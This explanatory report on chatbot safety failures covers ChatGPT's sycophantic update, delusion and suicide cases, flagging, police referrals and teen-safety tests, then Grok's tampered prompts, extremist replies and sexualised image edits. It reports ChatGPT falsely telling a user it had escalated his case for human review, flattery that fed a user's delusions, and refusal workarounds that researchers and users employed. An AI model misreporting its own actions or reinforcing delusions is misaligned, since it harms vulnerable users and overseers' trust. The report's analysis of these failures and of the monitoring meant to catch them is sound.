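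None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published principles discouraged sycophancy. Some of the experts who chatted with the model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable test results and released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

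A staged release, in which a small group gets a chatbot first, helps only if the operator measures what might go wrong. OpenAI's A/B test was a staged release, but it did not stop the update because OpenAI measured approval, which the fault increased.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a launch even when other results look good, and to add a sycophancy test. It also planned an early testing stage for volunteers who want to give feedback. The first two changes directly address what went wrong in April. The third may help less, since volunteers could like a flattering version as much as the A/B testers did.

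### Why people approve of replies that harm them

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply a few seconds after reading it. If the reply encourages them to confront their boss, they face the consequences the next day and are unlikely to go back and change the rating.

The users most at risk may also be the most pleased with ChatGPT's replies. If it tells someone in a manic episode that their plan is brilliant, they have as little reason to complain as BlenderBot's hostile users did, and may well give the reply a thumbs-up.

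People's judgement is unreliable even when nobody is in distress. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites 2023 research by the AI company Anthropic on preference models, which developers train to predict which replies people will prefer. These models often scored a convincingly written reply that agreed with a user's misconception above an accurate one that contradicted it.

User ratings are still worth collecting, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they are a much better guide to whether a recipe worked or code ran than to whether a reply was good for the user.

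Before the update, OpenAI had evidence that the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe this research, which OpenAI did with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked another 981 people to use it daily for a month. Comparing heavier and lighter users cannot establish whether heavy use harmed people or unhappy people turned to ChatGPT more.

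The safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it did not need strong evidence.

### Millions of users, small percentages

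In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages translate into large numbers:

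- 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.07% is 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania.

The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly total would be a worse mistake, because someone who is suicidal one week may well be suicidal the next.

Both figures are uncertain because the conditions are rare. If 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection software found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, it would report about 0.07%, or 560,000 people, when the true number was 160,000. If the software flagged no one wrongly but missed half the real cases, a reported 0.07% would mean the true number was 1.12 million. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations could change the figures a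 lot. Even the clinicians it asked to judge ChatGPT's replies in this area often disagreed with one another.

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people in any large population have suicidal thoughts or psychotic episodes, and some will write about them to a chatbot they already use. The software cannot count people who never mention these experiences.

The figures help explain why the A/B test in April missed the danger. In a test with 100,000 users, about 70 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. Even if all of them had disliked the new version, overall approval would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

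### Allan Brooks's million words

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The episode lasted nearly a month. Brooks later gave his transcripts, more than a million words long, to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in April and restored the earlier version. The length of the conversation probably contributed, as it had with Bing Chat.

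Adler ran part of the transcripts through safety classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was special, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on live conversations at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose article Khaleej Times reprinted, report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

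One flagged message would have been weak evidence, because ChatGPT also agrees firmly with people who say that Paris is the capital of France and might tell a child that her poem is like no other. Hundreds of such replies over three weeks, all supporting the claim that one man must save the world, are much stronger evidence. OpenAI had the tools to find that pattern, but they could help users only if the company ran them and somebody acted on the results.

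When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he asked whether this was true, it said it had manually flagged the conversation, and a few hours later it told him the case was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". These claims were all false. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT cannot request a human review or see whether automatic flags exist.

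ChatGPT had also invented facts in its first months, but this one was damaging in a particular way, because a person who believes that a report has gone through has no reason to send another. Adler mentions a second distressed user, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. A fixed answer about how to contact the company would prevent most such errors, since the facts are few and seldom change.

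Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing severe psychological harm. OpenAI replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. When he objected, it explained that chatbots make things up and encouraged him to give bad replies a thumbs-down. He wrote again with excerpts from the chats, but the company still did not address the details. Adler sympathises with support staff who receive an enormous number of questions and are not trained for crises. Even so, Brooks had described the whole problem in writing and offered evidence, which is more than most monitoring systems get.

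### Flags without intervention

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted him (AI Humanist's *I'll help you with it*) and discouraged him from turning to his family.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, but the flags triggered no intervention (Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*). If that is right, the detection software worked in Raine's case, but the product lacked a rule for responding to what it detected. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

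Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still write something dangerous in between. A count of the recommendations does not measure the effect of the other messages.

Soon after the parents sued, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that some harmful content had got past its filters, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds and making its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. It also wanted ChatGPT to respond properly when someone mentions suicide in one chat and then starts another.

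In 2026, OpenAI addressed that last problem with safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, its measure of safe replies improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. These percentages alone do not show how many unsafe replies remained, because a 52% improvement could take the share of safe replies from 50% to 76% or from 10% to 15%.

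The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error in a summary could affect a user's later conversations. If a summary misrepresented a novelist's question about poisons, for example, ChatGPT might stay guarded with that person for weeks. OpenAI reports that replies in everyday chats stayed about as good as before, but that average would barely change if only a few users got worse replies.

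### The people who read the flagged chats

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence:

1. Software scans conversations and behaviour, using classifiers, lists of forbidden content and models that can reason about what they read.
2. Trained reviewers read what the software flags, together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour.
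3. They dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation.
4. If investigators find an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with millions of messages. A former member, whom the article calls Sarah, felt as if she was reading people's diaries for a living.

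A rough calculation shows how such a team can fall behind even with excellent software. Suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that the software catches 72 of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users. The reviewers then receive about 8,070 accounts a week, of which fewer than 1% are dangerous. At half an hour each, reading them takes about 4,000 hours, or the full working week of 100 people. OpenAI could raise the threshold for flagging an account so that reviewers receive fewer, but the software would then miss some of the 72.

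*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) cites leaked documents showing that people also read ChatGPT prompts to help improve the models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. These readers, who work for OpenAI or its contractors, can read just a sample, and they don't need to read it right away. Safety reviewers, however, need to reach the right conversation before the user acts, which takes more people or a better way of deciding what to read first.

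### Tumbler Ridge and the police

In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A Mother Jones investigation, described by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, found that the shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months and that some of ChatGPT's replies had given specific help.

OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account before the attack. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits alleging that the company should have alerted the authorities (Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*). Altman apologised publicly, and the company says it has since strengthened its rules for referring cases to the police. Employees had also urged OpenAI's leaders to notify police about violent conversations, but the leaders did not always do so.

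The families' case is easy to understand, because only OpenAI had the information, its staff could see that it was alarming, and a phone call would have taken almost no effort. A user who returns to the same fantasy for months without naming a date may also never meet the test of "imminent" danger, which a user who describes a plan for tomorrow meets easily. OpenAI has partly accepted this point, and its criteria now allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a time.

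A lower threshold can also cause harm. If fewer than 1% of flagged accounts belong to dangerous people, as in the calculation above, reporting them all would send police to thousands of homes where nobody had planned anything. Sending armed officers to someone in a mental-health crisis can lead to a death. And if people know that confiding a dark thought could bring the police, they may stop doing so, including to a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

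Hindsight also makes the warning signs before an attack seem clearer than they were. The public learns about flagged accounts only when their owners go on to kill. Judging OpenAI's threshold fairly would require information about the other flagged accounts as well.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). That is just over two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the company still refers very few cases. The total is not enough to judge whether it refers the right ones. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report would be most useful if it included how many referrals led police to a real threat and how long each case waited for a reviewer.

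Police also receive chats as evidence after a crime. Prosecutors in Tampa quoted a double-murder suspect's questions to ChatGPT in charging documents. OpenAI says it shared chat data with police after a shooting at Florida State University, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into the company over the case. Handing over records afterwards raises fewer difficulties because police already have a suspect and a crime, but it is too late to prevent that crime.

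### Warnings and pauses

Operators have options between ignoring a conversation and calling the police. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such chats, the company may temporarily pause the account. ChatGPT would also give all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers. On December 9, OpenAI presented in-chat warnings and temporary account pauses it had developed with Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent violence.

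These measures suit uncertain cases because mistakes do less harm. A crime writer who loses access for a few days has a fair complaint, but a police visit would be worse. Automatic measures also take effect without waiting for a reviewer, and a warning may make some people stop and think.

They are a weaker defence against a determined person. Someone whose account is paused can open another one or move to a different chatbot, and OpenAI then loses track of the conversation that worried it. Scatter Lab, which makes Zeta, introduced a similar escalating series of warnings, halts and resets that autumn, but it was mostly trying to keep stories within its rules, while OpenAI is trying to influence what people do offline. A fall in violent chats after a warning would not show that the warning had worked, because users could have learned not to write about their plans.

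### What ChatGPT for Teens promises

OpenAI argues that keeping teenagers away from AI until they are adults would be like asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18. Nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). This makes the case for access stronger for ChatGPT than for a companion app. But the figure doesn't show what else those teenagers use ChatGPT for in the same week, and a teenager who gets help with algebra can also write to it about self-harm.

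OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour and puts those who seem to be under 18 into a restricted version. When it is unsure, it treats the user as a minor (OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025)). Adults placed there by mistake can prove their age. This deals better with teenagers who lie about their birthday than Character.AI's early reliance on self-declared ages did, but it means asking some adults for identification.

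Parents can link their account to their teenager's. They cannot read the chats, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and reviewers find signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told linked parents if it removes the teenager's account over violence (Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). If parents never link an account, the teenager still gets the restricted version, but the parents get no alerts. As with Character.AI's weekly reports, the families that most need alerts may be the least likely to have set them up.

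On August 18, 2026, OpenAI brought many of these protections together as ChatGPT for Teens, which it said would focus on learning and have stronger safeguards.

### "Unacceptable risk"

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT before and after that launch with more than 4,000 prompts (TechRadar, *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*). In October 2026, it rated the new version an "unacceptable risk". The testers found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*), and some serious conversations about mental health triggered no alert to parents.

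In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programs, said OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect the chatbot to tell them if their child was in trouble, to avoid acting like a friend, and to help with homework without simply doing it. Torney said the chatbot behaved much as the earlier version had in all three respects.

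Torney's claim that little changed has better support than a single round of tests could give, because the group tested ChatGPT both before and after the launch. But OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model between the tests, which could have hidden or cancelled out an improvement.

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a moderate risk for teenagers in August 2025 and a high risk that October, even though its October report said the safeguards had improved (Common Sense Media, 2025). The harsher rating is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT became more dangerous. It may reflect a stricter view of what a product for teenagers should do, which is reasonable when a company advertises a version as safe for 13-year-olds.

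### "Safety Not Found"

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, published a report called *Safety Not Found*. Its researchers posed as children and asked ChatGPT about topics such as suicide and self-harm. They judged 41% of its replies harmful, and 82% after they used simple workarounds for its refusals, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm and wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. Parents received no alert in almost every case where the researchers expected one.

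Like the reporters who tested MyCity, CCDH chose questions where a bad answer would matter, so the 41% is not an overall failure rate. Newsroom America doesn't say how many replies the percentages are based on, so their precision is unclear. If the researchers judged 100 replies, the true rate for such questions could be anywhere from about 31% to 51%. With 1,000 replies, the range would be about 38% to 44%. Neither range is reassuring, and the jump to 82% is too large to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size.

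In an earlier test in 2025, CCDH classed more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. OpenAI responded that some conversations "may start out benign or exploratory but can shift into more sensitive territory", and that its work was continuing (FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*). That is true of many real conversations, but it is a weak answer to a test in which researchers could get dangerous advice by asking for it. The fall from more than half to 41% may reflect some progress, or it may come from different questions or a different standard. Finding out would require using the same prompts and judging the replies in the same way.

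The missing alerts are harder to interpret than the harmful replies. A simulated child has a new account with no history and asks suspiciously direct questions, so software that looks for changes over weeks might miss the test but still detect a real teenager in crisis. Reviewers might also recognise a test and dismiss it. But a teenager in crisis may also open a new account that night, and parents who have linked their accounts would still expect a warning. Using its own prompts, Common Sense Media also found missing alerts, which makes it less likely that CCDH's method caused its result.

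OpenAI has good reasons not to alert parents at every sad remark. Too many false alarms would lead parents to ignore the alerts, and an alert can endanger a teenager who is afraid of that parent. These reasons justify a careful threshold, but not one so high that no alert is sent when a 13-year-old asks for a goodbye letter.

Oregon sued OpenAI the week before CCDH published its report, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. CCDH says its 2025 research is helping the state's case. The claim that OpenAI misled parents may be easier to prove than the wrongful-death claim in the Raine case, because Oregon would have to show only that OpenAI promised protections that ChatGPT did not deliver, not how a particular conversation affected a particular child. Outsiders can test whether ChatGPT delivers those protections by opening an account and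 sending it prompts.

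## Grok on X: public replies, changed instructions and image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a private website and app, but it also answers publicly on Musk's social network X. Anyone can write "@grok" under a post, and the reply appears in the same thread. ChatGPT's worst replies, by contrast, usually reach one person in a private window. In 2025, changes to Grok's instructions led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa and later to praise Hitler. Around New Year 2026, users had it turn photographs of other people, including children, into sexualised images, which its account published on X.

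### Answering in front of an audience

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 requests to Grok from March to May 2025. Users made almost 80% of them inside existing threads, and Grok typically replied in under three minutes. In more than half of the requests, users asked for information or wanted a claim checked. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examined a separate collection of over a million tweets and found that people often asked Grok to settle political arguments, on subjects from Nigerian elections to vaccine safety.

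Grok works mainly from the user's own messages in a private chat, but on X it also receives posts by strangers, who may be joking, lying or insulting one another.

Most of Grok's public replies reach few people. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views and no likes, while Migliarini and colleagues found an average of about 39 likes per reply. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that a few replies attract most of the attention. A reply with few views can still do harm, since a sexualised picture posted under a woman's own photograph may be seen by people who know her.

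### South Africa in a baseball thread

On May 14, 2025, the account of a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok gave them and then went on to discuss attacks against white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). A user who asked how often HBO had changed its name got a similar reply, SpaceDaily reported. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted (Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*).

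More than a day later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of Grok's account on X, made at about 3:15 on the morning of the failure. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Somebody had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Baseball fans had not provoked Grok, so hostile users cannot explain this failure.

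An earlier sign of interference came in February, when users discovered that somebody had altered Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation to keep it from naming Musk, PolitiFact reported.

After the May incident, xAI promised further checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change (IT-Online). The first published version described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

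### Sixteen hours in July

Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend, the company added instructions to Grok's published prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that the instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could substantiate them.

Another change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. xAI later said that an update to the software around the model had added discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. The programmer Simon Willison searched the prompt history published on GitHub for one of the lines xAI blamed and did not find it. Anyone who checked GitHub that night would have read a different prompt from the one Grok was using. Willison suggested that xAI make the page update automatically.

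Grok soon praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Maginative, when a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it gave her a Jewish-sounding surname and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods.

xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and switched Grok's account off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change. Even if they noticed only at noon, Grok stayed on for more than three hours afterwards. They spent some of the day looking for the cause, but they did not need to know it to stop the public replies. Microsoft had limited Bing Chat before it fully understood that problem.

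### How ordinary instructions led to extremism

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what changes. It blamed these instructions:

- Tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
- Understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in the reply.
- Reply "just like a human", keep it engaging, and don't repeat information from the post.

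None of the instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, but they could still encourage antisemitic replies. If three people in a thread are trading antisemitic jokes and a fourth asks Grok what it thinks, reflecting the tone means making another joke. A refusal would conflict with the instruction to be engaging, and an objection might sound politically correct. Once Grok has posted its joke, its later replies in the thread can build on it, as Bing Chat's replies built on its earlier ones in a quarrel.

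This fits xAI's finding that the instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Migliarini and colleagues also found that users could get past Grok's safety training just by giving it a character to play or a tone to copy. Their data cover March to October 2025, so the weakness may have existed without the July instructions, although some examples could come from those 16 hours.

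xAI called the fault independent of the underlying language model, and reported that no other service using a Grok model was affected. If so, the model alone was not enough to cause the failure. The comparison does not separate the added instructions from the strangers' posts, however, because the private versions of Grok had neither. To do that, xAI could have put the same instructions in a private window and fed it the same threads.

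Musk put more of the blame on the model. On July 12, after several hours of trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, he wrote that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations can be true, since the instructions set off the posts but better training might have made the model refuse to praise Hitler, whatever tone it was told to copy.

Tests by The New York Times also suggest that changing a chatbot's prompt has a limited effect on its answers. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, according to The Decoder.

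When users later asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral joke about the earlier failure and called itself MechaHitler. xAI then added an instruction not to rely on what earlier versions of Grok had said (Willison (2025)).

Tay had also lasted about 16 hours on the same platform. Julia Stoyanovich, the computer scientist who criticised MyCity, saw a similar problem in both chatbots (NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*). But Tay's users had to find a command that made it repeat them, whereas Grok was following instructions in xAI's own software to match whatever users wrote. Banning Grok from learning from users, as critics had recommended for Tay, would not have helped, because Grok needed only the text of the thread it was replying to.

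Testing the full text the model received probably would have helped. xAI says that before release it tests new versions of Grok and tries its prompt on the kinds of people who use X. It does not say in its statement whether the July 7 update went through those tests.

### The case for fewer restrictions

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and wanted it to answer questions that other chatbots avoid. There is a good argument for this, since Zo's refusal to discuss religion made it useless to a teenager bullied for her religion, and official sources are sometimes wrong. The prompt that xAI published after the July incident still allowed politically incorrect claims, but only with empirical evidence, not anecdotes (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*). That is a sensible standard, and xAI was also one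 of the few large AI companies that published their prompts.

Grok could have followed that policy without producing the July posts. A chatbot can report an unpopular finding about crime without insulting anyone, and a willingness to offend does not make its answers more accurate. Users also found Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts before it answered questions on abortion and immigration, which cast doubt on the claim that Grok simply seeks the truth. xAI said it would correct this.

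### Pictures of people who never used Grok

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs by asking Grok, according to Newswav. The surge of sexualised images began on December 31, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made (The Decoder). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok typically refused to produce nudity but would put people in revealing clothes. A filter that detects only nudity misses the main harm, the sexualisation of a person by a stranger without her consent.

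Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe how X made this easier. Previously, a person had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it. On X, the photograph was often already there, and a single public request both generated and published the image, so the user had no separate chance to reconsider before posting it.

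The victims were often people who had only posted a picture. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in a sample from late December were replies to someone else. Indicator reported that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, a woman killed by an immigration agent in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to show a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini.

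Many of the safeguards used for other chatbots don't help a person whose photograph someone else has asked Grok to edit. Warnings, age checks and thumbs-down buttons are for the person making the request, who in this case got the image he wanted. A woman whose friend posted a photograph of her may not even have an X account.

### Estimating the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that also tested ChatGPT's protections for children, produced the best-known estimate. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) describes CCDH's random sample of 20,000 images. The New York Times (2026) made its own, deliberately cautious count. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours. The detection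 company Copyleaks watched part of Grok's output on December 31.

| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | 53% of 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire |
| Copyleaks | December 31 | About one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 suggestive or undressing images an hour |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 65% of about 4.6 million images were sexualised, or just over 3 million |
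| The New York Times | The same surge | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, had sexualised images of women |

The totals from CCDH and The New York Times differ less than they seem to. The newspaper counted only images of women, while CCDH also included men and children. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost two million.

CCDH used a random sample of 20,000 images, so the sampling error in its total is only about 30,000 images either way. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more. CCDH's figure also does not separate consensual from nonconsensual images, and some people, like Musk, were sharing pictures of themselves. Copyleaks tried to count nonconsensual images, but it saw only part of the output on the day the surge began, so its estimate is probably much too low for the days that followed.

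CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be more than 1,700 a day. Judging age from a picture adds more error. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages and found that 2% of all the images, sexualised or not, showed people who looked 18 or younger (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026)).

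### Paid users, blocked edits, blocked countries

On January 3, DW quoted a post from Grok's account that said "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Coming from a chatbot, this was no better evidence of action than ChatGPT's promise to Allan Brooks that it had reported his case. The company's own restrictions came later:

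1. On January 9, X limited image editing through Grok's account to paying users. (The Decoder gives January 8.) Subscribers could still undress people, and Grok's website still did it for free, Futurism reported.
2. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. This applied worldwide and to subscribers too.
3. X also blocked the generation of such images, as opposed to the editing of photographs, in countries where they are illegal.

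Charging for the feature meant fewer people could use it, and the payment records might help identify those who did. It also meant X was selling access to a tool it knew people were abusing.

By January 13 and 14, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Most of the drop therefore came before X announced the block on edits. The payment rule probably explains much of it, though X may have tightened its filters earlier without announcing it. The same update found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit images than its account on X.

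Fontana and colleagues collected about two million Grok conversations from February 19 to March 27, 2026, and examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A language model flagged 2,643 of these as requests for intimate images of real people that Grok had fulfilled. One researcher checked all the flagged conversations, to limit how many people saw the material, and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

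The difference between 65% and 3% does not measure how much the problem changed, because CCDH counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. They also had no comparable data from before the restrictions. Their result does show that some requests got past the block throughout the period. Many requests asked for a change of outfit, pose or fabric that could look harmless without the photograph, so a filter has to judge the request, the original picture and the result together.

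Nine of the 839 users involved accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases of abuse. Suspending those nine early might have prevented about 300 cases in the sample alone, unless they had opened new accounts.

About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Software classed 23% as private individuals, but it assigned roles correctly only 52% of the time in a check, so that share is a rough guess.

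An NBC report in April found more sexualised content, and WIRED later found sexualised videos of famous women on Grok's website. The company removed the videos (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

### Other companies' image tools

Most assistants on social networks, such as Meta AI on Instagram, answer in private, so other people see an abusive picture only if the user posts it. The same was true of Grok's website and app, although their filters were weaker than those on X.

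It is harder to establish how reliably other companies' tools refuse such edits. Oregon alleges in its lawsuit that Grok lacked industry-standard protections, including filters on requests and images, outside evaluations and monitoring of new workarounds. Oregon makes this claim as an opponent in court, and Fontana and colleagues say comparative studies are still needed.

Having the tool, the photographs and an audience in one place must have made a large difference, and refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Websites for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, and their operators had no reason to refuse requests. Yet The New York Times found that Grok's output in a few days surpassed the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other sites.

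### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January 2026, and TechSpot also lists France, Australia and Brazil. Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In late 2025, X had refused a request for data that Fontana and colleagues made under the same law, so they collected the data through ten accounts of their own, which probably broke X's rules.

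On January 23, 35 American attorneys general demanded further action from xAI (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI over Grok’s Creation of Nonconsensual* (2026)). They wanted it to remove the existing images and let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content (D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Such a setting would protect people who post their own pictures, but not someone whose picture a stranger uploads.

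Two of those states, Oregon and Virginia, sued on November 23, 2026. By then X and xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company (Duncan (2026), in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). Both states allege that the companies promoted Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. Oregon wants the company to give up its profits from the tool (Nanguneri (2026), in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized*). Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on what the court counts as a violation (Blair and Lewis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes made*).

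Oregon also points to Grok's "Spicy" mode, which turned images into sexualised video clips, as evidence that the company treated weak safeguards as a selling point. It cites a rise in the number of reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to a national tip line, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reports were not limited to images made by Grok, and a company that searches harder will report more. Oregon makes a more telling claim about removal, that almost 30% of the sexualised images of children CCDH identified were still public on X a week or more later.

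The company replied that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly once it learned of the misuse. It says it now screens every request and checks every image. Some users surely tried to get around the filters, especially to get explicit images of children. But AFP's examples from January were requests as plain as "put her in a bikini", which worked without any circumvention.

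Both states are relying on consumer protection law, which suits the claim that the company misled its users. It is an awkward fit for many of the people in the pictures, who may never have read about Grok's safeguards.

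## Experiments that hold the user or the chatbot constant

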